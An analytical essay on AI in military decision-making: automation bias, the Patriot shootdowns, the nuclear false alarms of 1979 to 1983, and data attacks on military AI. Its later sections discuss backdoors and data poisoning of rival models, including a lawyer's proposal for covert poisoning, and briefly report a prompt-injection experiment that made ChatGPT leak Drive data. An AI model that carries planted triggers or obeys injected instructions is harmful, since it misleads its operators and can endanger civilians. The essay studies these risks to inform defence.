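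The false report about the ship circulated across the military before anyone corrected it, so other documents may have drawn on it, although none of the published accounts describes circular reporting in this case. A correction sent only to the original readers would not reach the readers of those documents, and an analyst who later searches for the ship could still find the false claim. To withdraw the claim completely, the military would need a record of every document that used it.

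### Experiments on automation bias

The analyst's trust in the chatbot is an example of automation bias. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite research in which people in high-stakes settings accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80 percent of the time, even when the recommendations were demonstrably wrong. Such rates vary with the task, the time allowed and how often the machine has been right, so they do not apply directly to an analyst reading a chatbot's answer.

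The largest experiment in a national-security setting is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants made a first judgement and could then change it. Before making their final choice, some groups saw advice from either a human analyst or an AI system, and Horowitz and Kahn varied how competent they said the adviser was. They measured reliance on the advice by whether participants changed their answers after seeing it.

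Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. Participants' choices were also affected by how difficult the images were, their own confidence, and a description of the adviser as highly competent.

This pattern matters for the Pentagon's plan to give AI to all three million of its personnel. A short introductory course could take many of them from knowing little about AI and being wary of it to the level of knowledge at which people trust it most. Intelligence officials similarly complained to CNN that younger analysts who are used to these tools may trust them too readily. But the participants in the experiment were members of the public, and their AI adviser labelled pictures. An officer with years of training may be harder to persuade,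 while a well-written paragraph that gives reasons may be more persuasive than a label.

A wider review suggests that the kind of task matters. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses came mainly in tasks that required a decision, and the gains in tasks that required creating something, such as text. The Special Operations analyst gave AI a task of each type. AI usually helps with work like writing up the report, but identifying the cargo required a judgement. The well-written report made the mistake about the cargo harder to notice.

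### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Soldiers trusted faulty machine conclusions long before chatbots existed. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The first, in March, was the British Tornado mentioned earlier. The second, on 2 April, was a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet, which the system had wrongly classified as a ballistic missile. Its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed. Between the two incidents, an American F-16 pilot's cockpit equipment warned him that a radar had locked on to him. He fired at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery, but nobody died.

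The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot's software had classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The radar had detected a real object, but the software misclassified it. The crew queried the aircraft's identification transponder and received no reply, probably because the transponder had failed. They had about a minute to decide, and they could not easily compare their screen with the wider air picture because much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

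A task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot operations were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach made sense for the heavy missile attacks the designers had in mind. In Iraq, however, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles over about a month, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

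These figures show why a low error rate can still be dangerous. Two losses in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. But the batteries engaged only 11 targets, nine missiles and the two aircraft, so 18 percent of what they engaged was friendly. An operator who knew only that the software was nearly always right about aircraft would badly overestimate how often it was right when it reported an attack.

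The Patriot crew and the commanders in the ship case differed most in the time they had. The crew had a minute and an incomplete picture, so they could do little. Preparing to board the ship took long enough that an officer could have asked for the manifest before the first aircraft took off.

### A more reliable model or a better human-machine team

Engineers can respond to these errors by making the models more accurate. The Maritime Executive notes that recent models are less likely than older ones to produce made-up results, though they still make mistakes. Developers can measure improvement on questions with known answers, and every user benefits when a better model replaces a worse one. If the chatbot had identified the cargo correctly, the lack of a check would have done no harm.

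In *From Reliability to Fit*, C. Anthony Pfaff (2026) of the US Army War College argues that armed forces should ask whether the whole team of people, models and tools suits its situation. He draws on the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that AI is often most dangerous when it is most reliable, because its users stop paying attention. A system that fails more often keeps them alert. Pfaff adds that people who hand over their thinking to AI may gradually lose the skill they would need to take it back.

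A simple calculation gives the limits of that argument. Let e be the share of a model's answers that contain a false claim, and v the share of those that users catch. The share of answers that carry a false claim onward is then

e(1 − v)

| Model | False answers (e) | Caught by users (v) | False claims passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor model, alert users | 10% | 80% | 2.0% |
| Better model, relaxed users | 4% | 30% | 2.8% |
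| Very good model, no checking | 1% | 0% | 1.0% |

The better model in the second row makes things worse, as Zerilli and his colleagues warn. But once a model errs in fewer than 2 percent of its answers, a smaller share of the claims it passes on are false than with the poor model, even if nobody checks them. The danger is greatest when a model is good enough to win trust but not good enough to use without checks. Higher output can cancel the gain. If the very good model lets analysts write three times as many reports, the total number of false claims rises by half. Several veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI is increasing the pressure on analysts to produce and distribute reports quickly.

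Average reliability is also a poor guide to whether rare and alarming claims are true. Suppose analysts ask a chatbot about a million ships, one of which carries weapons components. If the chatbot identifies that ship but wrongly reports such components on one ship in 10,000, it raises about 100 false alarms for the one true alarm. A model with a tenth of that error rate would still raise about ten. Commanders should therefore check the evidence behind such a report, even if the model scores well overall.

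Pfaff divides fit into three parts. Representational fit is whether the system presents relevant information accurately and intelligibly. Inferential fit is whether people and machines together produce plausible explanations that suit the context. Adaptive fit is whether those explanations lead to timely decisions and whether feedback improves later ones. In the case of the ship, representational fit would have required telling the report's readers that a chatbot had identified the cargo, and from which records. Inferential fit would have required someone to consider innocent uses for the items on the manifest. Adaptive fit would have required telling the chatbot's other users about the error, and it is not known whether anyone did.

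Pfaff does not test his argument, and part of it applies poorly to the ship. He borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which do not. He accepts that measures of reliability work reasonably well for puzzles and reserves his main criticism for systems that predict an enemy's intentions or propose plans. What a ship is carrying is a puzzle, so it falls outside his main criticism. He also wants commanders to judge fit over repeated cycles of decision and feedback, but a mistaken boarding of a Chinese ship could do harm in a single cycle.

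People and procedures also contributed to the failure. The analyst did not catch the error, the format hid how the report was produced, and the closer review came after aircraft had launched. Officials told CNN that no single set of rules governs how the military must verify AI-generated information before acting on it. An armed force could address much of this without a better model, for instance by requiring someone other than the report's author to read the original records before forces move. That reader should start with the manifest and the intercepts, because reading the chatbot's summary first is likely to influence how they interpret the records.

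The weight given to each remedy should depend on the time available. When commanders have hours, adding a second reader is a small burden compared with a confrontation at sea. A missile crew with one minute has to rely mostly on its software, its training, and rules others have set in advance for when the system may fire without a human decision.

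## False warnings of nuclear attack

A president responding to a reported nuclear attack might have only a few minutes longer than the Patriot crew had. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the network of sensors, command posts, links and procedures that informs the president's decision and carries it out. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) lists the five functions US policy assigns to it: detecting and describing an attack, planning a response, connecting the president with advisers, receiving and executing the president's orders, and managing the forces. NC3 must also satisfy the "always/never rule", which requires that nuclear weapons always work as the president orders and that nobody ever be able to use them without the president's authority.

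Warning systems must likewise detect real attacks without reporting false ones. If they miss a real attack, the missiles may destroy command posts and weapons before anyone can respond, so a rival that expects a miss will lower its estimate of q, the chance of an effective response. A false warning may lead leaders to retaliate against a country that has not attacked. A rival that fears this will raise its estimate of m, the chance that the defender mistakes restraint for attack.

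### Why catching more attacks means more false alarms

Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the US warning system after a series of false alarms. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), explains that satellites look for the heat of a burning missile motor and compare it with the recorded heat signatures of Soviet missiles. Some harmless events in the atmosphere and on the ground look similar to a launch. A system will miss some launches if it ignores doubtful signals, but reporting them all will swamp its operators.

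Detecting slightly more launches can cause many more false alarms. Suppose a satellite detects 99 percent of launches and misclassifies 1 in 10,000 harmless events as launches, and the readings from both kinds of event follow bell curves of equal width. Adjusting the satellite to detect 99.9 percent of launches would raise its false-alarm rate to about 16 in 10,000.

The United States chose sensitive sensors and relied on people to sort the results. Duty officers at four command posts discussed doubtful data in a "missile display conference". In 1979 they held 1,544 routine conferences and another 78 about possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 about possible threats. If the danger seemed real, senior officers joined a "threat assessment conference", and the president would have joined a "missile attack conference". Hart and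 Goldwater counted four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980, and found that no missile attack conference had ever taken place.

On 3 October 1979, a coastal radar raised a false alarm when it mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile. Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, took a call about it at four in the morning. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him as wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

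### Test data on a live display, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command responsible for missile warning, falsely showed a mass Soviet attack. The best official account is a memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Jimmy Carter, which Odom forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). A simulated attack meant for a test had entered the live warning display, and NORAD's computers then automatically sent it to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

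Early press reports blamed someone at NORAD for loading the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) corrects this story, explaining that test software was running on NORAD's computers and its output somehow reached the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

The sensors worked correctly, but an error arose when their data was processed. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, and they began the procedures for a mass raid. But the Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, also received some data directly from the sensors. Within 60 seconds, officers there noticed that NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, while the satellites and radars showed none.

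Brown told Carter that officers had identified the warning as false in under six minutes. An Air Force history entry, *November 9, 1979*, gives eight minutes from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's all-clear. Either would have been dangerously slow in a real attack of this kind, because radars then gave only three to seven minutes' warning of missiles fired from submarines near the coast. During the false alarm, ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Brown stressed that nobody had put nuclear forces on alert.

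Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". His letter is unusually direct evidence that a rival noticed a data failure and complained that it might cause a war, although Brezhnev may also have wanted to embarrass Washington. Carter's government replied that the message was "inaccurate and unacceptable".

### A failing chip, May and June 1980

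NORAD constantly sent filler messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980, a 46-cent chip in the equipment that prepared the messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos.

Brown's memorandum to Carter, the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), describes two false warnings. On 28 May, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, too briefly for anyone to act. At 2:26 in the morning on 3 June, it showed two submarine-launched missiles and then 200. In under two minutes, SAC had ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Twelve minutes after the first false report that morning, the Pentagon's display also began to show missiles, including 220 that had supposedly landed.

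The data became corrupted during transmission, after NORAD's computers had analyzed it. NORAD's own display received its data by another route and showed no attack, and NORAD could not see what it was sending to everyone else.

According to Hart and Goldwater, the officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the direct sensor feeds showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different numbers. Even so, the alert at SAC lasted 33 minutes. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack, but the conference set off further precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off.

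NORAD then installed a program to catch any repeat of the error. On 6 June, the error recurred while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. The program failed to catch it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, blamed weak software checking of outgoing messages. After the June alarms, NORAD changed the format of the filler messages and began to display what it was sending. SAC told its duty officer to compare the direct and processed data, in most circumstances, before alerting the crews.

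Officials disagreed about how dangerous the June alarms had been. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way come close to nuclear war, because people had corrected the machine's error. But GAO told Congress in 1985 that earlier false warnings had brought US forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The record supports the senators' view that a launch was not close, since the incident never reached the stage that would have involved the president. However, precautions began before anyone had confirmed the data, which supports GAO's concern.

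The danger also depends on how leaders plan to respond to a warning. By late 1979, US war plans included an option to launch land-based missiles before Soviet warheads arrived. Odom objected in a memorandum (National Security Archive, 2019) that warning systems were "just not good enough" to show that the missiles were under attack.

Brown also worried that repeated false alarms would lead officers to ignore a real one. He called command and control an essential part of the nuclear deterrent and warned that further incidents might weaken American confidence in the system or Soviet perceptions of it. He proposed making repairs with as little publicity as possible. That would limit the damage to the system's reputation, but a rival that had already heard about the alarms would learn little about the repairs.

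### A Soviet satellite alarm, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding an early-warning bunker south of Moscow (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). The system reported the launch of an American missile, and then of four more (*Nuclear false alarm*, Physics Today).

The error behind this alarm arose during data collection. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected from high clouds registered on a satellite as missile exhaust. A check for tampering or transmission errors would have found nothing wrong, because the computers were accurately relaying the satellite's data.

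Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* says that Petrov decided in less than five minutes that the report was false, and describes his decision as largely a guess. He thought an American attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the recently installed satellite system. RFE/RL reports that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. This was weak evidence of a false alarm in the first minutes, because radar cannot detect a distant missile until the missile rises above the horizon. Land-based missiles take about 30 minutes to travel between the continents, so Petrov had more time than officers facing a submarine attack, but much of that time would have passed before the radars could confirm or rule out an attack.

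RFE/RL's claim that passing on the warning would probably have led to nuclear war is doubtful, because an alert had already gone automatically to the general staff and Soviet planners had organised their forces mainly to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards. The evidence for this incident is also weaker than for the American ones, which officials documented within weeks. It comes largely from Petrov's later interviews, and according to Peace Magazine, Russia's government has neither acknowledged nor denied the event.

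### How likely an alarm is to be true

Officers in all three cases doubted the alarm, and their doubt was reasonable because when attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even if the warning system is accurate. Suppose a system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 in 10,000 days without an attack. Suppose also that, in a quiet period, the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million. Over 100 million such days, the system would detect 99 of 100 attacks and give about 10,000 false alarms. Only about 1 percent of its alarms would therefore indicate a real attack.

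Now suppose a severe crisis raises the daily chance of attack to one in 100. Over 10,000 such days there would again be 100 attacks and 99 correct alarms, but only about one false alarm. An alarm from the same equipment would now be correct about 99 percent of the time.

| Chance of attack that day | Probability of attack after an alarm | Probability if a second, independent sensor shows nothing |
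|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 50% |

The last column applies the odds formula from the discussion of data fusion to a second sensor with the same error rates. In peacetime, an attack is almost ruled out if the second sensor detects nothing. In the crisis, the same result leaves an attack as likely as not, because an attack was already likely and the second sensor misses one in 100. The check that officers relied on in 1979 and 1980 might therefore not have reassured them during a confrontation.

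A corrupted message is more dangerous in a crisis because officers who would have dismissed it a month earlier have good grounds to believe it, and they may have only minutes to find evidence against it. The political scientist Scott Sagan has criticised official confidence in human safeguards on similar grounds. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the false alerts could have had worse consequences if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension.

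The crisis figure of 99 percent also assumes that false alarms remain as rare as in peacetime. They may become more common when forces move, states test missiles, or a rival jams sensors that also serve conventional forces, a risk discussed below. If the false-alarm rate rises to one in 100, the chance that an alarm in the crisis signals a real attack falls to 50 percent. Officers who trust the system's peacetime record would still put that chance at 99 percent.

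Even the peacetime rate in the example is generous, since the four threat assessment conferences in the 21 months before Hart and Goldwater reported amount to about one every 160 days. At that rate, the probability that an alarm during the crisis signaled a real attack would be about 62 percent. Earlier records suggest fewer serious alarms. Brzezinski (1978) told Carter in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* that there had been seven since 1960. But the two counts may define alarms differently, and Hart and Goldwater found that NORAD had kept no records of computer and communications errors before June 1980.

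Petrov's case is the closest of the three to the crisis example. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and the United States was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe. Petrov still rejected the alarm, which shows that tension does not always overwhelm judgement, but one officer's decision is not enough to estimate how often it would.

### Confirmation by different sensors

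The main technical protection against false warnings is to confirm an alarm with a sensor that works on a different physical principle, a practice called dual phenomenology. A satellite detects the heat of a rocket motor, while a radar detects echoes from a solid object. Sunlight on a cloud may resemble a rocket's exhaust to the satellite, but it does not produce the radar track of a missile.

Requiring two sensors to agree greatly reduces false alarms if their errors are independent. With the rates in the example, both would raise a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days. An alarm from both would mean an attack about 99 percent of the time, even in peacetime. However, both would detect only 98 percent of attacks, so reducing false alarms again increases the number of missed attacks.

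Waiting for confirmation also takes time. Warning satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' notice of an attack by land-based missiles, and early-warning radars gave about 15, so radar confirmation would have come after about half the warning time had passed. Leaders would have had much less time in a submarine attack.

Hays attributes the guidance on using two different physical principles to the lessons of 1979 and 1980. But Hart and Goldwater wrote that it had been a basic feature of the system "for many years" before their report. The guidance therefore predated the false alarms, which exposed a weakness in how the system applied it.

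The system was vulnerable because data from separate sensors passed through the same computers. A radar and a satellite can fail independently, but a fault in software that processes data from both can produce matching false reports. Suppose such a fault produces false reports of a complete attack once in 100,000 days. In peacetime, the probability that a confirmed alarm is real then falls from 99 percent to about 9 percent, even though neither sensor has become less accurate. The 1979 test data caused this kind of false alarm at NORAD, where the display showed a coherent attack that no sensor had detected.

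Direct feeds to the other command posts bypassed NORAD's computers, but not every sensor had them. According to Hart and Goldwater, only the satellites and the main radar for submarine-launched missiles sent data directly to all four posts. The radars that tracked land-based missiles reported only to NORAD, so officers at the other posts had no independent view of those tracks.

An AI system that combines satellite and radar data would be a new shared layer of this kind. If it misread an unusual event, it could present one error as agreement between two sensors. Poisoned training data could cause the same failure. Keeping the original feeds on a separate display would let officers check one sensor against the other, if they had time and were willing to believe the feeds over the AI system.

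### The case for and against AI in warning

AI could help officers use their limited time. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019) that automation could identify threats faster in a complex environment, improve reliability and give leaders more time to decide. For decades, states have used simpler nuclear automation that follows rules human experts wrote in advance. A machine-learning system might also find weak signs of an attack across many sources, including some that operators lack time to examine.

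Warning systems also have more to detect than they did in 1980. Hays points to hypersonic glide vehicles, weapons that threaten satellites, and missile exchanges between nuclear-armed neighbours, none of which the designers of the 1960s system had in mind. A model that recognised these threats could reduce missed attacks.

The main objection is that nobody has data from a real nuclear missile attack. A model can learn from missile tests and space launches what a single launch looks like, but not how a rival would start a nuclear war. Developers would have to simulate attacks, and the model would learn their assumptions. For example, Petrov's belief that a real attack would involve many missiles led him to the right answer in 1983, but a model that had learned it might classify a small strike aimed at command posts as a false alarm.

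Engineers cannot verify a claim such as "99 percent detection" because they can measure how many simulated attacks a model catches but have no real attacks for comparison. False alarm rates are easier to measure because harmless events are common. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model mistakes fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmless events for an attack, testers would need to run it on about 30,000 such events without a single error. If each routine conference in Hart and Goldwater's count supplied one test case, collecting that many would take about 12 years. Modern sensors probably produce cases much faster, but a crisis may produce kinds of events absent from the peacetime record.

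Horowitz and colleagues also warned that learning systems are vulnerable to adversarial inputs and data poisoning, and that operators may defer to these systems instead of using their own judgement. They concluded in 2019 that such systems were not mature enough to work without human control in nuclear operations. AI models have improved enormously since then, but the attack data they need is still missing.

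Officers also may not know why a model has raised an alarm. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that people cannot normally see how an AI system reaches its conclusions, and so cannot be certain that its assessment is right. In June 1980 the officers could list their reasons for rejecting the data, and a colleague could check each one, which would not be possible if a model gave only a probability.

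If the model can start an alert on its own, it adds its false alarms to those of the existing sensors. If it can cancel one, it adds its missed attacks. It would be safer to use the model to flag disagreements between feeds for officers, since a mistaken flag would take some of their time but would not start or stop an alert. Even a simple comparison program could easily have found the twos that appeared on some displays in 1980 but not on others.

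### Human control and the data behind the decision

US law and policy require human involvement in the use of nuclear weapons. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 is a statement of policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires "positive human actions". In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate that a human would remain in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In January 2026, Hays cited both as evidence of current policy and of growing momentum to bring AI into NC3.

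In November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which was China's clearest commitment on the issue. Their statement is not a treaty, and Biden has since left office. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France had made a broader pledge to keep humans involved in actions critical to informing and executing such decisions. Russia is not a party to either statement.

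The US–China statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the software that labels a satellite reading, combines it with a radar track or filters the alarms that reach an officer. The American, British and French wording also covers "informing" the decision, but it does not specify how accurate the information must be or what the human must be able to check.

None of these commitments clearly covers the steps forces take before a leader decides anything. In 1980, false data led bomber crews to start their engines and an airborne command post to take off. Hart and Goldwater defended the bomber alert as a prudent way to protect aircraft that would have only minutes to escape. A rival watching those aircraft might still have mistaken the alert for preparations for an attack. Reporters asked Pentagon officials at the time whether an American alert could set off a Soviet one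 in a "chain reaction", and one official expressed only the hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

Data can also largely determine the outcome when a human is present. The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter in case an American strike killed its leaders. According to the National Security Archive, if contact with the leadership had failed and sensors had detected nuclear explosions, a few officers in a bunker could have launched rockets that transmitted firing orders to the missile force. The officers would have had formal control, but with communications cut they would have had little way to check whether the sensors were right.

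An American officer who saw only an AI system's combined assessment would be in a similar position. This arrangement could satisfy every promise of human control, but the officer would still lack the separate sensor feeds that showed the 1979 and 1980 warnings were false.

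## Attacks on data as a strategy, and the risk of escalation

The false warnings of 1979 and 1980 were accidents, but a rival could try to cause similar failures on purpose. Deliberate attacks on data are older than AI. During the Vietnam War, US forces used computers to process data from sensors in the jungles of Laos and target North Vietnamese supplies. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the project was mildly successful at best, and the enemy spoofed it easily.

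Fooling those sensors affected one campaign, but AI now has a much wider role. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), written after the war with Iran, described AI as central to American warfighting. A rival gains more from corrupting a dataset as more decisions depend on it.

### Corruption compared with destruction

Bresnick and Probasco expect adversaries to keep attacking bases, ships and tanks, and also to target the networks, data centres, undersea cables and data that military AI needs. Attacks on data centres have already happened. Early in the war with Iran, Iranian forces struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, which disrupted banking and consumer services, according to CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*. On 11 March a strike on a data centre linked to Iran's Bank Sepah interrupted salary payments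 to parts of the Iranian military.

Corrupted data can go unnoticed, as a spoofed signal can, whereas bombing a data centre or jamming a signal alerts the owner at once. James Acton's *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020) gives the example of Stuxnet, a virus reportedly made by the United States and Israel. It destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant while the monitoring equipment showed operators falsely reassuring readings.

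Civilian data are often the easiest to corrupt. AI systems generally work better with more data, so armed forces mix commercial and public sources with their own. In June 2026, Sherman described reports to US Central Command that an adversary, probably Iran, was using commercial location data to track and target US forces. The data probably came from mobile phones. US forces could respond by feeding false positions into the same market, but civilian buyers would receive them too, and a false position might direct a missile at an apartment block. Bresnick and Probasco warn that data a state corrupts only to fool a targeting system can also cause economic losses and civilian harm.

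### How confident an attacker can be

An attacker who plants false data in peacetime has to wait until it needs them. Its chance of success on the day is roughly

a × sᵗ × w

Here a is the chance that the false data reach the system, s is the chance that they survive a given month without the defender finding or replacing them, t is the number of months, and w is the chance that surviving data have the intended effect. With a at 0.9, s at 0.97 and w at 0.7, the corruption has a 63 percent chance of working if the attacker uses it at once, but only a 30 percent chance after two years.

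In the earlier example, the rival had a reason to attack if its backdoor had more than about a 19 percent chance of working. With these numbers, the chance stays above 19 percent for about 39 months. If the defender rechecks and replaces its data often enough to raise the monthly chance of removing the backdoor from 3 to 10 percent, that period shrinks to about 11 months.

This decay could encourage war. A rival that would attack only with the backdoor has a reason to act before it disappears. The defender's plan to install a new model could therefore give the rival a deadline for attacking, without the defender knowing.

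The attacker will also be unsure of w. Acton points out that attackers cannot usually test a cyber weapon on the real target, because if the target discovers the weapon, it can clean its networks and fix the vulnerability. Attackers can run simulations, but these are only as good as their intelligence about the target. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay 2019) adds that almost every operation needs custom engineering and considerable intelligence work, possibly including human spies.

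AI systems have become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws since Lindsay wrote, which probably means the engineering takes less work and more data stores are within reach. Some attacks don't even require breaking into a system. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes an experiment in which researchers hid instructions in material that ChatGPT processed, causing the chatbot to leak personal data from a Google Drive account. But an intruder who reaches a database still has to work out which record a rival's officers will consult in a crisis and how they would react to a change in it.

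A cautious leader would probably treat hidden corruption as a supplement to an attack that already looked promising. Relying on such corruption makes more sense when the task is narrow and immediate. Israel reportedly used cyber operations to disable Syrian air defences during a single raid on a nuclear facility in 2007, which is much less demanding than keeping a backdoor working for years and then relying on it for an invasion.

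### The case for covert poisoning

Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, wants the United States to poison its rivals' military AI in peacetime. In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), he proposes doing so under Title 50 of the US Code, whose rules on covert action require a presidential finding and notice to Congress. He thinks using an AI engineer who secretly works for the United States inside a rival's programme would be the riskiest method but the most likely to succeed. Other methods include backdoors and small distortions that accumulate over time.

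Conti argues that poisoning data takes far fewer resources than finding the poisoned data. The laws of war do not strictly bind such operations in peacetime, but he would use them as a guide. To limit harm to civilians, planners would target military systems and design triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. He concedes that rivals could retaliate in kind, and that the United States is particularly exposed because its military uses open, commercial and foreign-derived data. If a poisoned system killed civilians, its owner might also blame the United States.

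The proposal has two intended benefits that conflict. The first is that a rival distrusting its AI may hesitate or return to slower human judgement. The second is that the AI makes errors, such as a drone misidentifying an American vehicle. But the rival must suspect tampering to distrust its AI, and that suspicion will lead it to look for the flaw that was supposed to produce the errors.

Making a rival doubt its data seems more likely to strengthen deterrence than causing errors in it. If Chinese planners thought their targeting models might fail against US ships, they would expect an invasion to go worse. Errors help mainly after a war has begun, and before then they could help start one. Conti counts "operational miscalculation", including misfires, among the benefits, but a misfire by a nuclear-armed rival during a crisis could kill the people the operation was meant to protect. His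 safeguard, a narrow trigger, also depends on knowing how the rival's system will behave, which is hard to establish without testing it.

The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* takes a calmer view, concluding that military AI creates no vulnerabilities that differ in kind from existing cyber risks, but that interference has graver consequences once an alliance relies on AI to see and decide. It judges people to be more vulnerable than the data, algorithms or computing power. These findings draw on a scan for emerging trends, expert interviews, an off-the-record workshop in Washington and scenario-building, carried out with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist.

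These methods collect informed opinion and can reveal possibilities planners have missed, but they do not measure how often attacks succeed or how governments respond. The claim about vulnerabilities is convincing for databases and sensors, which spies and soldiers have deceived for generations. It is less convincing for a trained model, because a backdoor learned in training can remain after the defender deletes the false documents that caused it.

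### Proving reliability without revealing weaknesses

A defender that wants to deter should convince rivals that its data are reliable. Revealing the proof may show them how to attack the data, but if the defender keeps it secret, they remain free to doubt. The political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long describe this trade-off for secret military capabilities in general. They argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states are more likely to signal a capability that they could duplicate and that the adversary may be unable to counter.

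Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, illustrate the trade-off with US decisions during the Cold War.

| Capability | Likely effect of exposure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking Soviet missile submarines, 1960s | The Soviets could make their submarines quieter | The US kept it secret until a spy ring exposed it, then took years to recover part of the capability |
| CANOPY WING, an alleged programme to disrupt Soviet command systems, early 1980s | The Soviets could fix the flaws fairly easily | The US kept it secret, but East German intelligence learned of it |
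| Intercepting Soviet air-defence radio, 1983 | The Soviets would find new procedures and encryption costly, and their air-defence forces would resist the change | The US released intercepts to show that Moscow had lied about shooting down a Korean airliner |
| Stealth aircraft, 1980s | The Soviets might learn how to detect them | The US let the Soviets learn that stealth worked while reportedly feeding them false technical details |

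The stealth case suggests that a defender could advertise good data by publishing the position of a hidden unit without saying which sensor found it. Each announcement would still let the rival rule out some sources, such as satellites that were not overhead at the time.

Reliability is also harder to show than a single capability, because it is a success rate. Suppose a rival thinks it equally likely that the defender identifies 95 percent of attacks or only 70 percent. One correct identification makes the higher figure only slightly more likely. If the tests are independent, the rival must see eight correct identifications in a row before it is 90 percent sure of the higher figure. It will also suspect that the defender is publicising successes and hiding failures.

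The attacker has its own disclosure problem, which Lindsay calls the "cyber commitment problem". A state cannot easily use hidden data corruption as a threat, because proving the threat is real lets the target repair its systems. So the attacker stays silent, and the two governments may enter a crisis with incompatible beliefs about who would win.

Suppose a defender and a rival are disputing territory worth 100 to each, and war would cost each of them 10. The defender thinks it has a 77 percent chance of winning, so it expects 67 from war. The rival has a backdoor and thinks its own chance is 60 percent, so it expects 50. No division of the territory can give both sides what they expect from fighting, because their expectations total 117 and the territory is worth only 100. If the defender knew about the backdoor and agreed with the rival's estimate, it would expect only 30 from war. The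 expectations would then total 80, which leaves room for a settlement. But if the rival told the defender about the backdoor, the defender could remove it.

Secrecy also keeps parts of the attacking government uninformed. Green and Long write that very few US officials know about all of their country's clandestine programmes, and that even participants in classified wargames may be told only to trust that a capability exists. A diplomat could therefore sincerely deny an intrusion that another agency had carried out, and the rival would have good reason to think the diplomat was lying.

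### A defender who discovers tampering

The first route to escalation begins when a defender finds malicious software in a warning or command system. Analysts need time to work out whether the software can only copy data or can also alter them, and in a fast-moving crisis leaders may have to decide before the analysts finish. Acton notes that even if the software is only for spying, the intruder could use the same opening to attack until the defender finds and closes it. Leaders who expect to lose their view of the battlefield may then act before that happens.

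Leaders can fear sabotage without any evidence of tampering. Suppose they think there is a 20 percent chance that a rival has secretly sabotaged their command system, and that a search would find the sabotage only one time in five. If the search finds nothing, they should still put the chance at about 17 percent. If the search would find sabotage 99 percent of the time, finding nothing would lower the chance to about 0.25 percent. Acton adds that operators may prefer to blame a failure on an attacker if they would otherwise be held responsible. The Atlantic Council researchers also warn that interference with complex AI systems is hard to distinguish from a malfunction.

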